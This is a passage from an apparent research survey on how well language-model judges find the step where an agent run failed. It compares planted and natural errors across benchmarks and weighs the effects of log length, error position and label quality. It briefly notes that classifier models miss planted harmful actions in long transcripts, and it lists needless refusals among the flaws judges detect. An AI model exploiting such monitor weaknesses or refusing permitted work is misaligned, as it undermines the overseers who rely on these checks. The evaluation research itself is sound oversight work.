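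The researchers simulated company assistants and wrote each fault into something the assistant relies on, such as a procedure document, a knowledge-base entry or a tool description. In one run, a clerk asks the assistant to check a $45,000 consulting invoice. The procedure document says that invoices under $50,000 need only standard approval, but the company has since lowered that limit to $25,000. The assistant reads the outdated document at step 2 and clears the payment, ignoring database entries showing that the procurement office hasn't signed off. An audit flags the payment, and the clerk complains.

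The judge reads the complaint and the log, working backwards from the final reply, and names the step where the error entered. Its reported accuracy on the 60 faulty runs was 72.7%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 85%, but that isn't a whole number of runs out of 60, so the score may come from a subset. On the ten longest runs, which had about 15 steps each, it was right four times. If the overall score covers all 60 runs, it was right in about 79% of the other 50. The longest runs look harder, but the Wilson interval for four out of ten is 17% to 69%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

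The other length groups are also small, with 36 runs of two to eight steps and 14 runs of nine to 11. Zhao and colleagues give a separate accuracy figure only for the longest group. The faults and stories differ from run to run, so this isn't a test of one error at several lengths. The complaint also usually reveals the right answer, which is a much stronger hint than most judges get.

A study published in May 2026 found that frontier models acting as classifiers missed planted harmful actions more often in very long transcripts.

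### Lower odds of a lucky guess

Part of the drop in accuracy on natural runs occurs because random guesses are right less often on longer logs. On Who&When, for example, a random guess is right 19% of the time on the short, automatically generated logs and 4% of the time on the longer hand-built ones. The scores in the table are corrected for chance as described earlier, so 0 means no better than guessing. Each judge read the whole log without knowing the right answer to the task. The GPT-4o figures come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from *TRAJDEBUG*.

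| Judge | Short logs | Long logs | Short logs, corrected | Long logs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 13.8% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 20.7% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.8% | 27.6% | 0.34 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing on either set, so its ten-point fall doesn't show whether length matters. For GPT-5.4, the correction removes nearly all of the fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 still did worse on the long logs after correction, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain with 58 logs.

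Chance explains much less of the fall in scores in LongRCA Bench. Of the 290 runs in its shortest group, 145 had exactly 63 steps and the rest had at least ten, so a random guess would be right at most 5.8% of the time. The chance-corrected score for judges that read the whole log at once is therefore at least 0.17 in that group, compared with at most about 0.05 in the next group.

In Who&When, accuracy at naming the faulty agent fell as logs from the hand-built system got longer. That system always has the same five agents, so a longer log doesn't make the right agent harder to guess by chance. The drop also suggests that something besides chance is involved.

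### Harder tasks

Long runs often come from different tasks than short ones. This is clear in the *TRAJDEBUG* results because the same judges read all seven task sets. The last column averages the published scores of the seven models that answered from a single prompt.

| Task set | Runs | Average steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 126 | 8.7 | 39.8% |
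| GAIA (web research) | 49 | 28.7 | 30.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 400 | 29.3 | 45.7% |
| Who&When, hand-built | 58 | 51.6 | 18.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 50 | 51.8 | 22.3% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 100 | 60.0 | 13.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 86 | 119.7 | 14.0% |

The judges were generally less accurate on longer runs, but there were large exceptions. They scored 16 points higher on τ²-Bench than on GAIA, although the runs are almost equally long. They also did better on τ²-Bench than on the Who&When logs that are less than a third as long. ALFWorld runs were just as hard to judge as the programming runs, which are twice as long.

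The length groups in LongRCA Bench have the same problem. Runs of service tasks (VitaBench) and web tasks (WebArena Verified) average 55 and 59 steps, while programming and terminal runs average more than 270. The shortest group probably consists mostly of service and web tasks, and the longest group contains few or none of them. The steep fall after 63 steps could therefore be partly due to the change in task type.

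Zhang, Feng and colleagues split the runs in each task set into thirds by length. On travel planning, the largest set, with 685 runs, judges that read the whole log at once were right on 10.1% of the shortest logs, 2.2% of the middle ones and 1.3% of the longest. On VitaBench, the figures were 38.9%, 8.3% and 11.1%, in the same order. In both sets, all six methods did worse on the longest third than on the shortest. On WebArena Verified, most methods did best on the middle third. On programming tasks, judges that read the whole log at once were almost always wrong, whatever its length.

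So the fall still appears in two of the four task sets that were large enough to split. But the tasks within a set still differ. A complicated trip takes more steps to plan than a simple one, and its errors may be subtler.

Five different agents attempted each of Fan and colleagues' 200 tasks, so a researcher could compare the same judge on a short and a long run of the same task. That would be a stricter comparison than their own analysis of long runs, which sorts runs only by length.

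In GAIA, longer runs also failed more often. Of the 59 runs with eight or more steps, which make up nearly a quarter of the total, 52 failed, compared with 167 of all 250 runs. A judge gets credit on an error-free run if it marks no errors, and Fan and colleagues found that judges tend to mark too many steps as correct. A lenient judge would therefore score lower on the longest quarter even if length had no effect on its reading. In BFCL, long runs failed less often than short ones, so failure rates can't explain a drop in every dataset.

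### Too much text

Judges may also lose details in long texts, as models do in the reading tests described earlier. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, noting that models located errors more accurately when they judged the log step by step, receiving it gradually, than when they read it all at once.

However, step-by-step judging lost accuracy more steeply than the other methods as logs grew in Who&When, and on LongRCA Bench it was less accurate overall than reading everything at once (5.3% against 7.6%). If text volume were the main problem, judging step by step should hold up better on longer logs. But the false alarms that build up when a judge checks every step, described earlier, could hide any benefit from reading less at a time, and these results can't separate the two effects.

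*TRAJDEBUG* also cut off logs at a fixed limit for the models that answered from a single prompt, so the evidence for some errors in long runs may have been missing. When *TRAJDEBUG* replaced its summaries with the same truncation in ablation tests, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.0% on τ²-Bench and from 24.4% to 15.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Part of the length effect measured for the single-prompt judges may therefore come from the limit on their input. A researcher testing length should check that every judge receives the whole transcript.

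The amount of text after the error may also affect accuracy. In LongRCA Bench, accuracy didn't consistently fall as more steps followed the error. The method that reads the whole log at once was right in 4.8% of travel-planning runs that ended within 16 steps of the error and in 3.5% of those that continued for at least 88 steps after it. On VitaBench, all six methods did best when 18 to 34 steps followed the error. On WebArena Verified, accuracy fell from 28.6% when the run ended within nine steps of the error to 4.5% when it continued for 34 or more. Because the errors in these runs arose naturally, those followed by many steps may differ in kind from those that end a run quickly.

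RCTA provides a more direct test, because it passes only selected excerpts to the final judgement. Zhang, Feng and colleagues replaced its chosen excerpts with the same number of evenly spaced ones and removed the clues about where the excerpts came from. The share of runs in which the excerpts included the true error step fell by 25.5 points, but accuracy fell by only six, from 28% to 22% of the 200 runs. So in many runs the judge chose the wrong step even though the excerpts included the right one, and shortening the text can't fix that.

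### More plausible wrong answers

Longer runs also contain more mistakes that a judge could wrongly blame for the failure. In the 50 failed runs annotated for *TRAJDEBUG*, the number of errors per run rose with length. Annotators marked 381 of the 1,373 steps (28%) as errors, most of which the agent later repaired. This is probably an undercount because a step counted as an error only if all three annotators independently called it wrong.

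In one 49-step airline run, the candidate errors accumulate. A customer wants to move two flights, and also wants to upgrade to business class if it fits a $200 budget. At step 13 the agent leaves a $30 insurance fee out of the cost. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, which the airline's policy forbids because all flights in a booking must be in the same cabin. From step 33 to 43 it proposes split payments and retries cards that have already failed, then hands the customer over to a human.

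The annotators blamed step 25. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* also identified step 25, after grouping 15 suspicious passages into nine errors and keeping four of those as possible causes. A judge that blamed the failed payments instead would be choosing a real mistake much closer to the visible failure. Those payments failed after step 26, so a judge could not have blamed them if the run had ended there.

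Removing repaired and harmless errors from the list of candidates helps. Without that stage, the method's accuracy fell from 24.4% to 16.3% on the programming runs and from 52.8% to 46.3% on τ²-Bench. The first drop amounts to seven runs out of 86, but the second amounts to 26 out of 400.

Judges also tend to pick the consequences of an error instead of its source, and they have more room to make this mistake when more steps follow the error. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues looked at 41 runs in which one agent had given another a faulty instruction. RCTA's answers were on average 24 steps too late. Without the earlier instructions that RCTA normally attaches to its excerpts, the average was 32 steps, and the share of late answers rose from 40% to 60%.

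TRACE shows the same pattern on a small scale. In the invoice run, three later steps look faulty because they follow the outdated procedure. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with one that assessed each step separately. On the ten longest runs, their judge found four of the errors and the other found two. They suggest that a judge looking at one step at a time can't distinguish the step where an error started from later steps that passed it on. That seems plausible, but the difference is only two runs.

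These findings suggest that wrong candidates probably cause at least part of the fall, but they don't show how much, because longer runs contain both more errors and more text. A direct test would check which steps the judge picks when it is wrong. If it usually picks real but harmless mistakes, the wrong candidates are the cause. If it usually picks sound steps, it has probably misread the log. This test requires a dataset with every error labelled. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, may be suitable because it labels individual parts of a log with an error type and an impact.

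### Less certain labels

On natural runs, people also find it harder to agree on where a long run went wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG*, pairs of annotators chose the same critical step 91.2% of the time on τ²-Bench, where runs average 29 steps, and 66.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, where they average 120. The researchers dropped 24 of the 110 programming runs because no two of the three annotators agreed, so the SWE-Bench Pro figure would have been lower if those runs had been included.

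In LongRCA Bench, pairs of annotators named the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs named steps more than 20 apart. Two experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be better than a single annotator's. Still, a judge that did as well as a typical annotator might score only about 40% on this dataset. Some of the judges' answers marked wrong on long runs may be reasonable.

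### Reasoning modes

Extended reasoning has reduced the fall in accuracy for some judges but not for others. In 2025, judges did poorly on the 58 hand-built logs of Who&When. Reading the whole log at once, GPT-4o named the right step in 4.4% of cases, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 10.3% and DeepSeek R1 in 3.5%. Judging step by step, they got 7.9%, 13.8% and 6.9%. But prompting the judge to explain its reasoning improved accuracy in every comparison Zhang and colleagues made.

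Newer reasoning models seem to handle long transcripts better. Fan and colleagues found that, on the longest quarter of runs, Gemini 3 Flash lost a lot of accuracy without extended reasoning but stayed fairly stable with it. They call this an interesting exception but don't give separate figures for it. Their main results also bear on the question because the four task sets differ in length. The table shows how many points of first-error accuracy each model gained with extended reasoning, and gives the average number of agent steps in brackets.

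| Model | HotpotQA (4) | GAIA (7) | BFCL (10) | τ²-Bench (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.4 | +12.0 | +23.2 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +4.0 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.6 | +4.4 | −8.4 | −2.8 |

On the short HotpotQA runs, reasoning added at most four points, or ten runs out of 250. On τ²-Bench it added 8 to 16 points for three of the four models. This fits the idea that reasoning matters more in longer logs, but BFCL doesn't follow the pattern, since only Gemini gained much there. The task sets also differ in subject, so the extra benefit on τ²-Bench may come from checking the agent's actions against a written policy.

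GPT-5.2 did worse with reasoning than without it on the two sets with the longest runs. The chat version, which doesn't use extended reasoning, did better than both, scoring 58.0% on BFCL and 58.4% on τ²-Bench. Fan and colleagues suspect that its training for dialogue helps it follow exchanges over many turns, while the reasoning version may be better suited to hard single questions, but they didn't test this.

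## Results for errors at different positions

On the longest runs, Fan and colleagues' judges lost more accuracy at finding the first error than at labelling individual steps. A longer run can have more text before the error, more text after it, or more steps between the error and the facts that expose it. "Position" can refer to any of these distances or to a fourth, and the table shows all four for the wrong cancellation in the twelve-step log.

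| Sense of position | In the twelve-step log | How it might lead to a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Depth from the start | 4 steps come before the error | The judge blames a sound step before it reaches the error |
| Distance from the end | 7 steps follow the error | Later text crowds out the detail |
| Distance from the contradicting evidence | The order list is 2 steps earlier | The judge doesn't connect the two steps |
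| Distance from visible consequences | No consequence appears | The judge blames a symptom, or sees no symptom and passes the log |

The last row is empty because the customer never learns which order the agent cancelled. If they asked at step 9 why the lamp had disappeared from their account, the distance would be four steps. In most published experiments, moving an error also changes the other distances.

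### Early, middle and late errors

In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of two multi-agent systems, MACNET and DyLAN, on mathematics problems. They picked a step at random, restarted the system there with an instruction to make a particular kind of mistake, and kept the run if it failed. They collected 1,200 failed runs for each combination of system and problem set, or 4,800 in total. The runs were short, averaging 8.5 steps on the school-level problems (GSM8k).

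Three judges were tested on 800 held-out runs. Random guessing picked the right step 11.8% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, with a simple prompt that included the correct answer to the problem, scored 11.0%. Averaging its ratings across four roles, such as "conservative" and "skeptical", raised that to 16.4%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 73.1% after training on the other 4,000 runs.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about current judges. The trained Qwen3-1.7B's score of 73.1% may not be the rate at which it named the right step. Before training, the model scored 50.9% even though its AUC of 0.505 meant that it ranked steps no better than chance, and a judge at chance should name the right step about 12% of the time. The accuracy figures may instead measure something else, perhaps the share of steps it correctly sorted into faulty and sound. The AUCs are safer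 evidence that training helped: the trained model's was 0.76, up from 0.505, while GPT-4o-mini's was 0.52.

Feng and colleagues were mainly interested in prediction sets. Instead of naming one step, their method returns a stretch of consecutive steps that contains the error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. A judge first gives every step a suspicion score. Then, for each of $n$ labelled runs set aside for calibration, the researchers work out the lowest threshold at which the true error stays in the set. They sort these thresholds and use the one at rank

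$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the chosen probability. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 80%, that is the 80th smallest. The guarantee holds for any judge, provided that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but a poor judge may produce sets too long to be useful.

They divided the GSM8k runs by whether the error was in the first, middle or last third. The table shows the average share of a DyLAN run that the method could rule out while keeping the error 80% of the time. In each cell, the first figure uses GPT-4o-mini's scores and the second uses the trained model's.

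| How the method discards steps | Early errors | Middle errors | Late errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end only | 64%, 65% | 43%, 44% | 20%, 20% |
| From the start only | 10%, 9% | 31%, 31% | 53%, 52% |
| From both ends | 17%, 18% | 59%, 63% | 40%, 40% |
| In any order | 21%, 78% | 18%, 66% | 16%, 34% |

In the first three rows, a judge that guesses does as well as a trained one, so the figures mostly reflect where the errors are. The table does not give accuracies by position. The method learns its threshold from runs in the same set. If the errors are spread evenly over the first third of the run, keeping the first 27% of the steps retains 80% of the errors without anyone reading the transcript.

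The choice of judge affects the results in the last row, where the method can drop any step and the remaining steps need not be consecutive. With the trained model, the share of steps ruled out falls from early to middle to late errors, on MACNET too (82%, 75% and 63%), so there is no dip for middle errors.

Feng and colleagues also took 100 failed MACNET runs from each set and restarted them at the step the trained model rated most suspicious. The second attempt succeeded in 76% of runs with early errors, 67% with middle ones and 71% with late ones. These rates differ by four to nine points, and each has a reported uncertainty of four or five points, so chance could explain the differences. The rates also depend on how well the agent recovers, as well as on how well the judge finds the error.

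### Faults at the first, second and third search

Some questions take several searches to answer. In one example from Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), *When Failures Propagate*, the agent must name the president of a new country that set up a truth commission jointly with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. The agent has to find the birth country (Indonesia), then the commission's other founder (East Timor), then the president. Each round of searching is called a hop.

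Pothuru and colleagues took runs that ended in a correct answer, corrupted the results of one hop and let the agent continue. They scored judges only on runs where the final answer was now wrong, since a fault that the agent repairs hasn't caused a failure. The judge received the correct answer and had to name the earliest hop that went wrong.

In one experiment, the errors were fairly easy to see. The search returned nothing, returned irrelevant documents, or included an added false or outdated claim. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, answering three-hop questions from MuSiQue. In the other experiment, the researchers changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant document. They used Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini as agents, had each judge the other's runs, and took questions from HotpotQA as well as MuSiQue.

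| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damaged results** | | | |
| Agent still answered correctly | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Failed runs | 43 | 36 | 21 |
| Judge named the right hop | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| **One altered fact** | | | |
| Agent still answered correctly | 71% | 70% | 27% |
| Failed runs | 91 | 51 | 35 |
| Judge named the right hop | 43% | 49% | 57% |

For damaged results, the apparent improvement at hop 3 may come from the judge's tendency to name late hops. The judge named hop 3 in a third of the runs where the fault was at hop 1 or hop 2, and in 43% of the runs where it was at hop 3. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for the hop 3 score runs from 19% to 71%.

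With altered facts, the judges' accuracy rises more at later hops than the pooled scores show, because HotpotQA questions have only two hops and supplied 60 of the 91 failures at hop 1 and none at hop 3. On MuSiQue alone, the judges were right in 4 of 31 runs at hop 1 (13%), 10 of 28 at hop 2 (36%) and 20 of 35 at hop 3 (57%). Most of the rise at hop 3 comes from GPT-4o-mini judging Haiku's runs. It named hop 3 in 2 of 20 runs when the fault was at hop 1, 4 of 18 when it was at hop 2, and 18 of 25 when it was at hop 3, so a habit of naming hop 3 regardless of the fault's position can't explain its result. Haiku, judging GPT-4o-mini's runs, was right in 1 of 11 at hop 1, 4 of 10 at hop 2 and 2 of 10 at hop 3.

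A fault at a later hop is deeper in the run, closer to the end, and closer to the wrong answer, and any of these could make it easier to find. In the Satyo Husodo example, the researchers replaced "East Timor" at hop 2, and the agent finally reported that it couldn't find the president's name. The judge blamed hop 3, where the failure became visible. Neither experiment shows a dip at the middle hop that stands out from the noise, though the middle of three hops is hardly comparable to the middle of a long text.

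The failures with damaged results also came from mostly different base questions at each hop, 22 at hop 1, 18 at hop 2 and 10 at hop 3. As with other replayed runs, the agent's repairs also affect which faults are left to score. Pothuru and colleagues hadn't yet run a control without a planted fault. If the agent failed 5% of the time anyway, about a quarter of the failures with damaged results would be unrelated to the planted fault.

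They also tested a method that checks how much of the correct answer's wording appears in each hop's documents and identifies the earliest hop with too little as the source of the failure. On damaged results, it was right 91% of the time when the damage was at hop 1 and never when it was at hop 2 or 3, because it named hop 1 in 96% of all failures. Averaging its accuracy over the three hops would have made it look somewhat skilled at locating errors.

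### Skewed datasets and judges' habits

Feng and colleagues found that natural errors are also unevenly spread, with the decisive errors in Who&When heavily concentrated early in the run. Their prediction sets reflect this. With GPT-4o-mini's scores, discarding steps from the end ruled out 31% of a run on average, compared with 12% when discarding from the start.

The planted errors in Who&When Pro, by contrast, tend to come late. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a step-position baseline of the kind described under scoring. The baseline always names the last step or always the second-last, whichever suits the agent system, and it was right in 51.4% of the dataset's 6,257 text runs. Comparing a judge's scores on the two datasets therefore also compares early errors with late ones.

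Judges' own biases can also produce a position effect. Naagarajan and Streif examined which step GPT-4o named as decisive in 39 failed airline runs. The labelled step came 87% of the way through on average. In the 32 runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o named one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step six times. It was right on all seven shorter runs. With a prompt explaining that giving up counts as the decisive step, its average answer moved from 28% to 73% of the way through.

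Xu and Gao found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were wrong, they usually named a step after the error. The test used 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent does household chores in a text game, each with 30 steps and one planted error. GPT-4.1 named the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and OpenAI's o3 in 56.3%. GPT-4.1 named a later step in 87 of its 128 wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 105 of 133. For both, the median late answer was eight steps after the error.

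When GPT-4.1 picked a wrong step, it chose one after the error 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 79% of the time. This tendency to answer late may be mostly due to where the errors are. They come at about step 9 on average, which leaves eight steps before them and 21 after, so a judge that picked a wrong step at random would choose a later one about 72% of the time.

Xu and Gao also ran a test that changes none of the four distances. The agent's recorded reasoning in these runs stops at the error, and the later steps show only its actions and their results. Another model wrote plausible reasoning for each later step, without altering the error or the length of the run. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, which could be chance, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0. Of the 67 correct answers that changed, 52 moved to a later step. The content after an error can apparently lead a judge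 away from it, in addition to any effect of the amount of content.

In 168 runs of a video-analysis agent, 123 of the planted errors were at the final step and 45 were at earlier steps. GPT-4.1 found 84 of the final-step errors (68%) and 27 of the earlier ones (60%). With so few runs, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### The middle of a long input

The reading tests that inspired these experiments vary depth at a fixed length, and accuracy still dips in the middle for some models. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found planted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while GPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the deepest dip. Its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered towards the end. The dip was much shallower in McCammon's test of finding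 quotations in congressional transcripts, with scores of 99.0% in the first third, 95.4% in the middle and 97.0% in the last.

The clearest evidence that models miss more planted errors in the middle of a text comes from a study of documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write 4,123 errors into 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, and had experts check the errors. They ranged from impossible dates to growth figures that contradict a table elsewhere in the document. Models found errors near the end most often, errors near the beginning less often, and errors in the middle least often.

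The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and they had to quote the faulty sentence and classify the error correctly. The best, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 48%, compared with 64% for human readers. He and colleagues spread the errors evenly through the documents, but they wrote a different error for each position. Some errors only fit in certain places, such as a calculation error, which needs a paragraph full of numbers. The mix of errors could therefore differ between the middle of a report and its beginning or end. Testing the same error at different positions in the same document would avoid this problem.

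Neither of the agent experiments could have reliably reproduced such a dip, because a judge reading an 8.5-step mathematics run or a three-hop search has far less text to lose track of. The 30-step runs in Xu and Gao's audit come closer, but Xu and Gao report how far off the wrong answers were rather than accuracy at each step.

### False claims in dialogue

There is little evidence on how a judge's accuracy depends on the turn at which a false claim enters a conversation. The most suitable dataset is probably *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *RankJudge* uses generated pairs of conversations about the same document, where one conversation in each pair has a single flaw at a known turn. The judge has to pick the better conversation, name the flawed turn and identify the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. After filtering, 652 pairs remained, and 21 models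 judged them.

Tang and colleagues analyse difficulty by type of flaw and by the user's behaviour. Judges found needless refusals and made-up answers easiest. The hardest flaws were failing to ask for clarification and burying the answer in a muddled reply. Each pair records which turn is flawed, so a researcher could recalculate the scores by turn, but would have to check that each type of flaw is equally common at every turn.

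Other dialogue studies plant false claims to test the model taking part in the conversation. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) repeats false premises over several turns and counts how often models that read both images and text correct them. Some models corrected them at a steady rate, while others corrected them less often after the first false turn. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) inserts a false answer into the history, always at turn 5. Its AI judge is given both the truth and the false claim, and checks only whether the model adopted the claim. A model that goes along with a false claim may be deferring to the user, so these results don't carry over to a judge reading the log afterwards.

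*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) is closer to a judging experiment, because it plants mistakes in games of twenty questions and tries to locate them. But the reference labels for its free-form games come from another language model and cover only 20 failed conversations, too few to break down by turn.

Evidence on wrong tool calls is just as scarce. The retrieval study is probably the closest published test, but its main experiments corrupt the search results, not the agent's own call.

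### Distance from the evidence and from the consequences

Judges seem to miss more errors when the evidence is spread across several turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined defects in a production system that takes customers' orders. The judge caught a smaller share of defects as the evidence for them widened from a single turn to the whole session. A reply in Vietnamese during an English conversation was easy to spot. In a harder case, a customer asked two questions about the products and then told the agent to confirm the order, referring to a proposal from three turns earlier. The judge scored one turn at a time, so it couldn't see that proposal. A judge with the full log might have caught the defect.

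*VISTA* (2025) shows that judges can perform much worse without context. On dialogues in which one turn contradicts an earlier one, GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 89 when it judged the full conversation. A procedure that used the same model to check claims separately scored about 25, and adding the dialogue back raised its score to 86. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, try to solve the same problem by storing each claim in a graph and comparing new claims with it, and report better recall of long-range inconsistencies.

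Neither comparison varies the distance between an error and the evidence needed to detect it while letting the judge read everything. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) runs a similar test with retrieved documents, placing contradictory ones close together or far apart. Claude 3 Sonnet did 18.8 points better when they were far apart, the opposite of what one would expect from a memory problem. The model is old and the texts aren't transcripts, but the result is a reason to test dependency distance directly before assuming that a longer gap makes an error harder to find.

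Mohammadi's study gives the cleanest comparison of errors with and without visible consequences. The judge told to check each step, mentioned under scoring, caught every fault that left the final reply unchanged, so it didn't need a visible consequence. No judge in the study reliably checked the reply itself. The study varied whether a consequence appeared, but not how far it was from the error. Varying the distance would require having the customer ask about the missing lamp earlier or later in a log of fixed length.

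## How planted errors differ from natural ones

A judge that does well on planted errors, as Mohammadi's did, could still miss the mistakes that agents make on their own.

### Labels, scale and selection

The best argument for planting errors is that natural errors are hard to label. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design came in a sound version and a buggy one, and most of the bugs were mistakes a code-writing model had made by itself. Every supposedly buggy version had failed a simulator test, but Mahmud inspected the narrowest failures and found that 6 of the 120 supposedly buggy designs were sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss.

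Mislabeled items become a bigger problem as judges improve. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the supposedly faulty items are really sound, a perfect judge will pass them and get a catch rate of only $1-\varepsilon$, which is 95% on Mahmud's original set. Researchers can avoid this by inserting an error into a sound transcript and confirming that the transcript is now faulty.

Confirming the damage is easy only for some kinds of edit. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which a language model wrote a false answer to go with each true one. A limit on output length cut one model's false answers down to a few words, and the procedure had no automatic way to catch this. When Ballı planted a similar fault in a set made by rule-based edits, comparing each edited answer with its original caught every case. The argument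 that planted errors have exact labels is therefore strongest for edits made by code, which also tend to be the crudest.

Natural errors are scarce. Feng and colleagues planted errors because the Who&When dataset was small and had little variety. Researchers also can't always reproduce the failures they find. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work in which researchers could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections of deep-learning bugs.

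Collections of natural errors are also biased, because they include only errors that somebody has noticed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this bias in code used at OpenAI to test critics, which are language models that review ChatGPT's answers. One test set contained bugs that a human rater had already pointed out, so those bugs were typically easier for people to spot.

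Suppose real logs contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers notice 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. A natural dataset built from the errors they notice will contain 45 obvious errors and 15 subtle ones. A judge that catches 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones would score 78% on this dataset but catch only 65% of the errors in the logs. A researcher who plants errors can include subtle errors that reviewers would overlook.

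### Whether people can tell them apart

Several groups have defended their planted errors by testing whether people can tell them from natural ones. In *CORRECT* (2025), four experts read an equal mix of agent runs with planted and natural errors. They judged 47.1% of the planted runs and 42.3% of the natural runs to be natural, so they were right about 48% of the time, slightly below chance. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python programmers sorted real and model-written bugs with 55% accuracy. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably separate its planted bugs from natural ones.

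Kong and colleagues also argued that the planted runs in *Aegis* resemble natural ones, based on measured distances between texts. The planted runs were about as far from a natural dataset as two natural datasets were from each other. Yet training a judge on those runs barely helped it with natural errors, so a model can apparently pick up differences that neither people nor a distance measure detect. McAleese and colleagues trained models to recognise code that a person had tampered with. Small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steadily with model size.

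Planted errors can also look convincing individually while differing as a group from natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators compared students' faulty programs with ones written by language models. They took 164 of the 196 model-written programs for students' work and rated the models' errors as more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78 on average). About two thirds of the models' errors were wrong conditions or boundary mistakes, the sort that appear in textbooks. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% of them went into a catch-all category. Annotators who select for plausibility will tend to prefer textbook errors, so filtering a planted set this way could make it less representative.

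### Seeded bugs in software testing

Software testers have planted bugs for decades to find out how good a set of tests is. A mutant is a program with one small planted change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. The tests "kill" the mutant if at least one test fails on it.

Mutation testing works if tests that detect mutants also tend to catch real bugs, even when the mutants don't resemble those bugs. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives the usual justification, the coupling effect, which holds that tests able to detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. The equivalent claim about AI judges would be that a judge which catches more planted errors also catches more natural ones, even if the two kinds look different.

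Evidence from software mostly supports using planted faults, called mutants, as substitutes for real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews the main studies. The first comparison found that mutants and real faults produced quite similar errors and failures, and a later one concluded that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. But a study of methods for deciding which tests to run first concluded that mutants might not be an effective substitute. One possible reason for such differences, according to the review, is that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults are. The positions of planted errors in transcripts could easily be unrepresentative in the same way.

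Planted bugs can also improve tests. *Knowledge-Guided Synthetic Bug Feedback for LLM-Based Unit Test Generation* (2026) describes KITE, which plants bugs modelled on the causes of past real bugs and uses them to strengthen its tests. KITE caught 125 of 172 real bugs, including 19 that none of six other methods caught. It caught 16 of those 19 only after improving its tests against planted bugs. However, most mutants are much simpler than KITE's. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may over-represent simple arithmetic and logical bugs.

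The coupling effect may be weaker for judges than for tests. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one, so how the bug is written doesn't matter. A judge reads the text, so an odd phrase or a value that doesn't fit the surrounding step can reveal the error.

### Judges tested on both kinds

In 2024 the main worry was that judges missed natural errors. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B and had experts mark the errors. All 12 models they tested as judges did much worse than people, and even GPT-4 and Claude 3 caught very few of the errors. Kamoi and colleagues chose not to use planted errors because they thought such errors couldn't test detection in realistic settings.

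Instead they designed tasks that models were likely to get wrong. GPT-4 made at least one error in about 62% of its responses. For one task, they had GPT-4 insert small factual mistakes into questions, and the model under test had to notice that the questions could no longer be answered. The researchers altered the questions, but any errors in the responses were the model's own. A researcher could do the same in the invented shop by giving a customer two orders numbered 4417 and 4471 and waiting for an agent to confuse them. A program can check which order the agent cancelled, so no human would need to label the error, but it might take hundreds of runs to get a few dozen errors.

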